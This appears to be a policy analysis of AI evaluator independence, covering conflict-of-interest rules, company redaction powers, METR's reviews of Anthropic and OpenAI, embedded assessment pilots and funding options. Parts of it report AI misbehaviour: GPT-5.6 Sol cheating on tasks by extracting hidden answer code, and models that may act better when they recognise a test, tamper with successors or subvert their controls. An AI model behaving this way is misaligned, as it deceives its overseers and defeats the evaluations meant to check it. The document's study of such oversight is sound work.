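Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' conflict policy takes about one. This criticism is weak, since AEF-1 is meant to set operating conditions for a whole evaluation. His better criticism is that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI. Medicine has spent decades working on conflicts of interest, and the Forum could have borrowed more from it.

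### Former employees and job offers

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator can truthfully answer "No" about someone who left the company a week ago, finished a consulting contract there last month or expects to join it next month.

The scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. An author with a three-year-old consulting contract has to mention it but can still publish. Bak-Coleman says that every conflict policy he has read sets some time limit of this kind.

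The most serious of his three examples is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published it on November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in the report's transparency section, but answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment.

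Both statements were accurate. The case therefore supports Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist, although METR told readers more than the checklist required. It remains doubtful whether the person should have stayed on the team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to rely heavily on the evaluators' judgement.

A job offer can create a stronger conflict of interest than a past salary because the company can still withdraw the offer. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 and has an $800,000 offer from the company she is evaluating. She thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the offer from 5% to 25%. That 20-point increase, applied to the $600,000 raise, means the report would cost her an average of $120,000 in the first year alone, which might discourage her from writing it.

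The 48-month rule doesn't deal with prospective jobs very well, since it covers past ties. US federal law offers a closer model: it generally bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule without shrinking its pool of experts much, because few testers are likely to be in job talks with the same company at once.

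Bak-Coleman's second example is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. The GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024, lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote Transluce's report on models' mental health behaviour, which evaluated GPT-4o. If his consulting ended when the card was published, it would remain relevant under a 48-month rule until August 2028.

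Transluce's minimum recusal rule applies to people who currently work for a developer, so it wouldn't have required Hewitt to step aside. The duty to report conflicts covers employees, board members and contractors whom Transluce supervises directly. An outside co-author may not belong to any of these groups. Transluce could close that gap by extending the duty to everyone named on a report.

The third example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. Bak-Coleman's source for the move is a September 2025 post by Cunningham, so he would have moved at least eight months before METR's Frontier Risk Report. That report evaluated OpenAI among others and credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his previous job.

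A former employee's bias is hard to predict. Some remain loyal to old colleagues or keep their shares, while others leave because they think the company is reckless. Former employees also know which of the company's claims deserve a closer look. This is a good argument for letting them take part, but not for withholding their past employment from readers.

### Control by a competitor

Requirement 2.2 prohibits control by the company under test but not by its rivals. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that requirement, although AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Any bias would then probably be towards harshness, which outsiders may not notice because they expect a biased evaluator to be lenient.

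When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they consider a panel member's tie to a company relevant if the company's drug or device "competes for use with a product addressed in the document". A member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor that joins one funding round often has very little.

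The Forum's September letter had already narrowed this gap for embedded evaluators. Its ban on ownership and governance applies to any frontier AI company, so a rival's subsidiary would be ineligible. The letter doesn't specify whether a minority stake like Anthropic's counts as ownership, but the Forum could settle that by setting a percentage threshold.

The companies' own conflict-of-interest tests may be narrower. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule wouldn't stop someone with OpenAI shares from assessing Anthropic. Anthropic also names Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. Under the Forum's letter, Accenture's eligibility would depend on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

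Individual testers can have the same conflict. Transluce and Apollo Research recuse people with a financial interest in the company being tested, but a tester with $1 million of Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI under either group's published minimum rules. A bad result for OpenAI might raise the value of those shares. A compromise based on the cardiologists' rule would let such a tester help design and run the tests but not interpret the results.

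### Relatives, friends and shared offices

AEF-1's questions about equity cover spouses, people in a similar relationship and dependants, but not siblings, which is why the man in Bak-Coleman's story gives his shares to his sister. Close friends and former colleagues raise a similar problem even when no money is involved, because few people enjoy writing that a friend's team has been careless.

METR disclosed in a report that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared workspace that also hosts some AI company staff (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict.

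The comparison is partly fair, but an accounting firm can usually send someone else, while METR has far fewer people to choose from. METR's disclosure is also too general to help readers much. "Some staff" could mean two people in operations or the lead author of the report on Anthropic. METR could say whether anyone who judged the evidence had a close personal tie to the company, without naming the person or describing the relationship.

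MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines conflicts of interest more broadly than the duty it imposes. The definition includes "financial or other personal considerations" that could compromise a researcher's judgement, but the policy then requires researchers to avoid or mitigate only financial conflicts, real or perceived.

Apart Research goes further on personal ties, requiring employees to tell designated contacts about romantic or sexual relationships that create an actual or perceived conflict. Managers have 48 hours to report a relationship with someone in their reporting line. The policy covers workplace relationships, but an evaluator could apply the same procedure to ties with the companies it tests. Private reporting suits such ties better than a public list. Friendships are harder to write rules for because people disagree about when a colleague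 becomes a friend.

### Hopes of future access and donors' shares

Some conflicts of interest affect the whole evaluating organization, so recusing one tester won't remove them. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence the current evaluation. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes the same criticism more bluntly, describing evaluators as subordinates who depend on the companies for access.

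A company can have a lot of control over an outside review of its work. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and could redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and it expects different terms in future.

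Readers would learn nothing about such a veto from a complete list of the testers' shares and former jobs. The Forum's letter comes closer to a remedy because it includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it doesn't expressly guarantee that the company will give the evaluator access again. The veto can only be removed through the access agreement, though a conflict policy can require the evaluator to disclose it.

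Bak-Coleman's last criticism is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A stricter rule than METR's or Transluce's would cover any large donor with a substantial stake, even if the donor had never worked for the company.

Evaluators can't easily enforce such a rule, because they don't know what their donors own. For example, an evaluator that receives money from Coefficient Giving may not know who now holds Dustin Moskovitz's former stake in Anthropic.

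### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

Defenders of looser rules usually argue that too few people without ties to the industry can do the work. Financial regulators have a similar problem, since many people who understand banks learned about them by working at one.

How serious the objection is depends on the rule. Suppose 20 people can judge whether a model would sabotage its operators, and nine of them worked for a frontier company in the past four years, three at each of three companies. A rule that excluded all nine would leave 11. A rule that excluded people only from evaluations of their former employer would leave 17 for each company. A disclosure rule would leave all 20.

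Most of the stricter rules that Bak-Coleman cites exclude hardly anyone. *PNAS* requires people to declare conflicts of interest, and the cardiologists' rule restricts only voting. The shortage of experts is a strong argument against banning former employees but a poor one against requiring them to disclose their former jobs.

Disclosure hasn't removed the bias in industry-sponsored drug trials, and a reader who learns that a tester used to work at OpenAI can't calculate how much to adjust the findings. Recusal is therefore worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, for the ties most likely to affect someone's judgement, such as large shareholdings and ongoing talks about a job.

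When a company has redacted much of the evidence behind an evaluation, readers can't check the evaluators' judgement, so information about the evaluators becomes more valuable. Defenders of evaluators also argue that critics should look for bad decisions instead of personal connections, which would be better if outsiders could see the decisions.

### An invented evaluator under both sets of rules

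Suppose a nonprofit called Fernhill tests a model made by a company called Orrin. Ana, who leads the work, left Orrin 14 months ago and has sold her shares. Ben, another tester, has a written job offer from Orrin. A donor who provides 40% of Fernhill's budget owns $300 million of Orrin's shares.

Fernhill meets requirement 2.2 because Orrin doesn't control it, and requirement 2.3 because it has published a policy and follows it. Whether Fernhill meets requirement 2.4 depends on how seriously it takes that requirement's general wording.

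| Tie | AEF-1's specific questions | AEF-1's general duty to disclose | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's former job | "No", since she doesn't work for Orrin now | Probably covers it | Disclose it, because 14 months is less than 48 |
| Ben's job offer | "No", since he hasn't started | Clearly covers it | Ben leaves the evaluation |
| The donor's shares | No specific question, according to Bak-Coleman | Arguably covers them if Fernhill knows | Disclose the stake and the donor's 40% share of the budget |

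The same standard can produce very different disclosures from the same facts. If Fernhill answers only the specific questions, its checklist shows no conflicts, although all three ties could affect the report. If it follows the general duty conscientiously, readers learn about Ben's offer and probably about the other two ties.

Under the stricter rules, Fernhill keeps Ana on this evaluation but loses Ben, who is a sixth of its capacity if it has six testers. If Ben is its only biologist, Fernhill may have to borrow one from another evaluator or drop that part of the test. Ben could instead pause his talks with Orrin until the report is out, though he would still know that Orrin was interested.

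Disclosing that one donor provides 40% of Fernhill's budget doesn't resolve the conflict of interest, and neither would recusal, because Fernhill would still depend on the donor's money. Fernhill would need other safeguards, such as a multi-year grant that the donor can't cancel in response to the findings.

### What a foundation could require

A foundation could start by requiring AEF-1 and adding the missing questions. Every tester would report any job, consulting contract or job talks they had in the past four years with the company under test or its direct competitors. The published report would list these ties for everyone who helped design the tests or interpret the results. A short statement would usually be enough, such as "Two of the seven evaluators worked for OpenAI within the past four years, and neither judged OpenAI's results."

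The grant could also require anyone who is discussing a job with the company, or who has a significant financial interest in it, to withdraw from the evaluation. The policy would have to define "significant." People with a large stake in a competitor could run tests but not decide on the conclusions.

A ban on joining the company for, say, six months after the report would go further, but it would be hard to enforce. California, where METR and many other groups work, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. An evaluator can still require staff to report job talks and take them off an evaluation.

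The foundation could ask the evaluator to appoint someone outside the testing team to receive private reports of conflicts involving testers' relatives and close friends. That person would decide on recusals and publish only the number of cases and the outcome of each. The foundation should not see the reports, because knowing about a tester's relationships would give it another kind of influence.

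The evaluator should also disclose any stake that an AI company holds in it. If an AI company controls the evaluator, the evaluator should turn down work on that company's rivals. Under this rule, Goodfire could keep Anthropic as an investor as long as it disclosed the stake and Anthropic did not control it.

Undisclosed donor shareholdings are the easiest gap for a foundation to close, because it already knows what it owns. It could tell each grantee about any significant holdings that it or its main donor has in AI companies, and let the grantee publish the information. Some donors will object on privacy grounds, but they could publish a range, such as "more than $100 million", or give to evaluators through a fund whose managers choose the grantees.

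Administering these rules takes staff time that a small evaluator may not have. The grant should pay for this work and for outside experts to replace people who must step aside. Otherwise an evaluator that finds a conflict late in a project will have a strong reason to decide that it isn't significant.

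## Why grant-funded evaluators still depend on companies for access

Grants can replace only some of what an evaluator gets from a company. An evaluator that refuses all company money, publishes its donors' holdings and recuses every tester with ties to the industry still needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The company also decides which records and staff the evaluator has access to, how much free computing it gets, what it may publish and whether it can come back.

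### What a company can withhold

Anyone can test a released model, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with testing only the finished model. A model might do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. As an example, Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, arguing that testing the final model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's argument is sound, though Apollo would benefit from its acceptance because it wants to do more work inside companies.

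Free computing is easier to overlook. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and would be worth many millions of dollars if METR resold them, though he is sure it wouldn't. Tokens are a weaker inducement than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them. But they also support its general research, so a company that stopped supplying them would disrupt more than the tests of its own models. An evaluator with $10 million in grants and $2 million in tokens gets a sixth of its resources from companies, even if no company pays it. If evaluators published the value of their tokens at list price, readers could see this.

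Grant-funded evaluators may depend on companies most for future access. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges says more bluntly that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out.

A harsh review doesn't always end an evaluator's access to a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the results of a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still let METR in for a much deeper study three months later. But Anthropic also benefits from inviting a well-known critic, and a lesser-known evaluator might not get a second chance.

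### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In that deeper study, published on November 5, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, the time between generations could shrink, and outsiders would have less time to notice a problem.

Bot Mutiny reports that the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. That is a little over half a year of one person's work to study a company with thousands of employees. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

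*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access Anthropic gave it as "unprecedented". The access included forecasts of a future model's measurements. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

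Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
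|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| The index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, which is why other analyses produce a wider range. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

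The public can't check much of this because Anthropic had a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

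Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds, in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. The defence is partly reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact.

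Redactions can also mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. If an evaluator has six pieces of evidence for a large speed-up and four against, and the company removes five of the six, readers see one for and four against. METR guarded against this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. The hidden case may be stronger, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

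Anthropic could control what METR examined as well as redact what it wrote. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Dropping a check can prevent a finding that the company might otherwise want to redact. Readers know about this dropped check only because METR was free to mention it.

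The tester who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the tester's work. These two facts remove some of the doubt about leaving the tester on the team.

Despite these limits, METR learned things that no outsider could have. Anthropic's public report in August described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite and described a speed-up of more than twofold as plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

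In a second report from the same visit, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction right over this review, and METR still published the disagreement.

### Approving a report and redacting it

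METR had worked under tighter terms in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) said at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

The results depended heavily on METR's judgement. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. If METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it counted them as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours. If it excluded them, the time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that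 the model wasn't far ahead of others.

When the evidence is this ambiguous, readers need to know that the evaluator chose its own words. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and that METR hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

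A company's power to block an evaluator's conclusion is more dangerous than its power to remove evidence, because an evaluator that loses evidence can still publish a warning. In these two cases, though, removing evidence had the larger visible effect. OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion in the Sol post but made no changes that METR considered problematic. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful, so readers of the Anthropic report can't check its conclusion.

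Anthropic's terms vary, so the contrast doesn't show that it always offers better ones. As late as October, Jurkovic and colleagues published their lighter review of another part of Anthropic's risk report under a contract that gave the company a veto. Anthropic announced stronger terms that month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), giving the six employees company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides which material belongs in them. A broad category such as "commercially sensitive" could cover nearly everything METR sees.

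### The Forum's five conditions and OpenAI's pilot

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a similar promise on September 12. On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its staff and non-public systems. The letter sets five minimum conditions and describes embedding as a complement to other oversight, such as public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

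OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations on November 16. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

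The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns.

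| The Forum's condition | Terms of the pilot | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies and no reward tied to findings | Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control; OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
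| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to explain where they disagree | Four organisations | They have mostly separate subjects, so two groups will rarely answer the same question |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; narrow, time-limited redactions | Apollo and Transluce will publish reports and can explain how redactions affected them | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
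| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee | Transluce's published terms don't mention lawsuits or continued funding |
| The same access as highly privileged employees | Selected models, data, records and staff | Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's |

Transluce's payment terms raise fairly few concerns about its independence. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace, all of which Transluce needs on site anyway. Transluce has to pay its staff from other sources, so its donors in effect subsidise an assessment of a company far richer than they are. That seems a reasonable trade-off for avoiding a fee.

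OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen people before sharing its secrets, but the same check could keep out a tester with a record of harsh reports. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It could also publish the number of staff OpenAI turned away.

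A cooling-off period could protect the public by stopping an assessor from taking a job at OpenAI soon after judging it. It could also stop an assessor who has seen OpenAI's secrets from going straight to a rival, which would mainly protect OpenAI. A period that begins when the report comes out would not prevent job talks during the assessment, which were the problem at Anthropic.

The pilot falls furthest short of the letter on publication. The Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish nothing about it, not even harmless details. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than showing them only to the managers who ran the tests, but the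 public still won't learn about the models that may matter most.

Apollo's terms are stronger in one way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to an Apollo thread quoted by Mowshowitz. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a planned test, Apollo has to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to keep an embarrassing remark out of the report. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

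Transluce takes disputes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee, which it can also approach directly. Direct access to the committee is the best feature of this arrangement, since the Forum asks for direct contact with a company's board. But no one outside OpenAI's governing structure decides the dispute.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' objections

A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted outside testing to confirm its safety claims, find blind spots, make capabilities and risks more transparent, and build trust. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI defended the pilot's narrower scope by saying that assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging "key, relevant and timely safety claims". OpenAI also told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers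 worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors in OpenAI's pilot have very narrow access. According to Von Arx, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

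The critics are right about the promise. Whether the pilot can still produce good work depends on the question it is trying to answer. Apollo may be able to judge whether training rewarded subversion from training data, test results and a few interviews, without reading anyone's messages. An assessor limited to a narrow list of documents will have much more trouble finding a danger that nobody anticipated when writing the list. As Von Arx said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." Conversations that reveal those blind spots are least likely when the company knows in advance who is talking to whom.

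Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But the Forum's first condition rules out other significant business with a frontier company, and work meant mainly for the company's own researchers comes close to counting as such business. It would be more accurate to call Goodfire a research partner.

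### What foundations can pay for

Dependence on companies for computing is the easiest kind to remove. If testing a model takes 400 tasks with five attempts each, at $30 an attempt, the tokens cost $60,000. A foundation that adds this to the grant lets the evaluator use an ordinary paid account, so it doesn't rely on the company for free use that could be withdrawn. Tests of AI agents cost more because the software around a model can change the result, so an evaluator may need to repeat them with several set-ups. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better set-up could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. The evaluator still pays the company it is testing, but on the same terms as any other customer.

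Foundations can also pay for more evaluations that need only public access. An evaluator can test a released model without signing a confidentiality agreement, and a second team can repeat the work. Such tests come too late to stop a launch, and they may miss what is happening inside the company. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump in progress with no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models made that explanation untenable and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Public testing is therefore worth funding for its independence, but it can't replace a visit like METR's.

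An evaluator with a $3 million budget could also struggle to pay $1 million to defend itself against a retaliatory lawsuit, even one it would probably win. A foundation could promise to cover the defence of any grantee that had followed an agreed procedure before publishing. An outside lawyer should decide whether the grantee qualifies, because a donor that chose which cases to defend would gain another way to punish grantees for unwelcome reports. The promise wouldn't excuse an evaluator that knowingly broke a confidentiality agreement. Paying a lawyer to negotiate that agreement properly would cost far less than a lawsuit and prevent some disputes.

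Evaluators find it hard to negotiate alone. If five groups can do an assessment and four refuse to accept a veto, the company can hire the fifth and still announce that it has an independent evaluator. Shared minimum terms make this harder. Foundations could pay for drafting them, with AEF-1 as a starting point, and for the staff time to debate them.

Evaluators currently have more bargaining power than usual. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised outside assessment, and Anthropic notes that companies that signed September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Few organisations can do this work credibly, so a company would find it awkward if most of them declined. Evaluators would need advice on competition law before agreeing to refuse together.

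Foundations could let grantees accept terms that allow the company to block a conclusion in a pilot, provided the grantees state the company's powers at the top of the report, as METR did in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For repeated work with the same company, the foundation could insist on the right to publish conclusions. This would be better than refusing to fund any assessment with such terms, which would have ruled out METR's work on Sol. METR considers that work "an excellent step forward" and explained its limits clearly.

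### What only companies or the law can provide

A grant cannot give evaluators access to an unreleased model, a training record or an honest conversation with an engineer. Companies could make their offers of access more dependable by signing contracts that guarantee access for two years, forbid the company to end it because of a finding, and let a neutral reviewer with no stake in the industry decide disputed redactions. The reviewer would see the evidence in confidence and could rule, for instance, that the report may include a growth rate but not the method behind it. A foundation could offer to pay the reviewer, but the company would have to agree to obey the ruling.

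Even a good contract guarantees access only until it expires. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank examiners work for the government, that banks can't opt out of supervision, and that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small for the comparison to hold. These points are the most persuasive part of his case, because they would apply even if METR's staff had no friends in the industry. METR can persuade or embarrass Anthropic, but it can't compel the company to produce a document.

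Only the law can require companies to admit qualified evaluators. A statute could also protect evaluators who publish in good faith from lawsuits and make it illegal for companies to retaliate by cutting off their access. Legislators can also demand evidence directly. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could let elected officials see what METR saw. The officials might also keep it secret, but then someone other than the company would have decided to do so.

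Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company knows more than most about this work, but it also has an interest in how much power the evaluators get. Legislators should therefore compare its draft with the Forum's conditions, starting with who decides on redactions and whether a company can remove an evaluator.

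## Company levies, pooled funds and public money as alternatives to grants

A law that required AI companies to give evaluators access would not settle who pays them. Companies, insurers, customers and governments could all spend more on testing than foundations do, but each has a stake in the results. Funding arrangements differ in who chooses the evaluator, who can stop the money and who sees the findings.

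| Source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop the money | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The company tested | The company | The company | The company, and the public if the contract allows |
| Voluntary pool | AI companies, perhaps with donors | The fund | Each contributor, for its own share | Whoever the fund's rules name |
| Compulsory levy | AI companies, by law | A fund administrator | The legislature | The company and an oversight body in full, the public in summary |
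| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, which often uses its own staff | Ministers or the legislature | The government, and the public if it publishes |
| Insurer or customer | The insurer, the customer or a company that wants their business | Usually whoever pays | Whoever pays | The parties to the contract |

### When a company hires its own auditor

Direct payment by the audited company is the simplest arrangement and gives the company the most control. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 survey by Brundage and colleagues, calls for auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The survey also calls for urgent work on payment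 models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

That last request matters because standard terms only partly prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. If three auditors all insist on the same access and the same right to publish, a company can't pick the one with the weakest contract, but it can still pick the one that passed nine of its last ten clients.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would leave more to the developer's discretion. It considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. It also sees a use for outsiders in specialised or classified subjects where the developer lacks data or expertise. It thinks a narrow check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any threshold. In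 its view, outside assessment can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them.

This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but the developer's own tests largely determine how close to the threshold a model seems to be, so a company that underestimates its model will also conclude that it needs little outside testing. In its report on third parties, the Forum even allows "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" to do some of the open-ended testing. They may do it well, but they aren't third parties, because the company employs them. The Forum lists sustainable funding as work still to be done and doesn't endorse a particular way to pay for testing.

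### What the Accord, Illinois and the EU require

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.

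Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date, each company will form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then.

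The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the deadline for hiring one by signing a contract. That deadline falls a month before the standards are due. Starting early could help if the auditor criticises a weak draft, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

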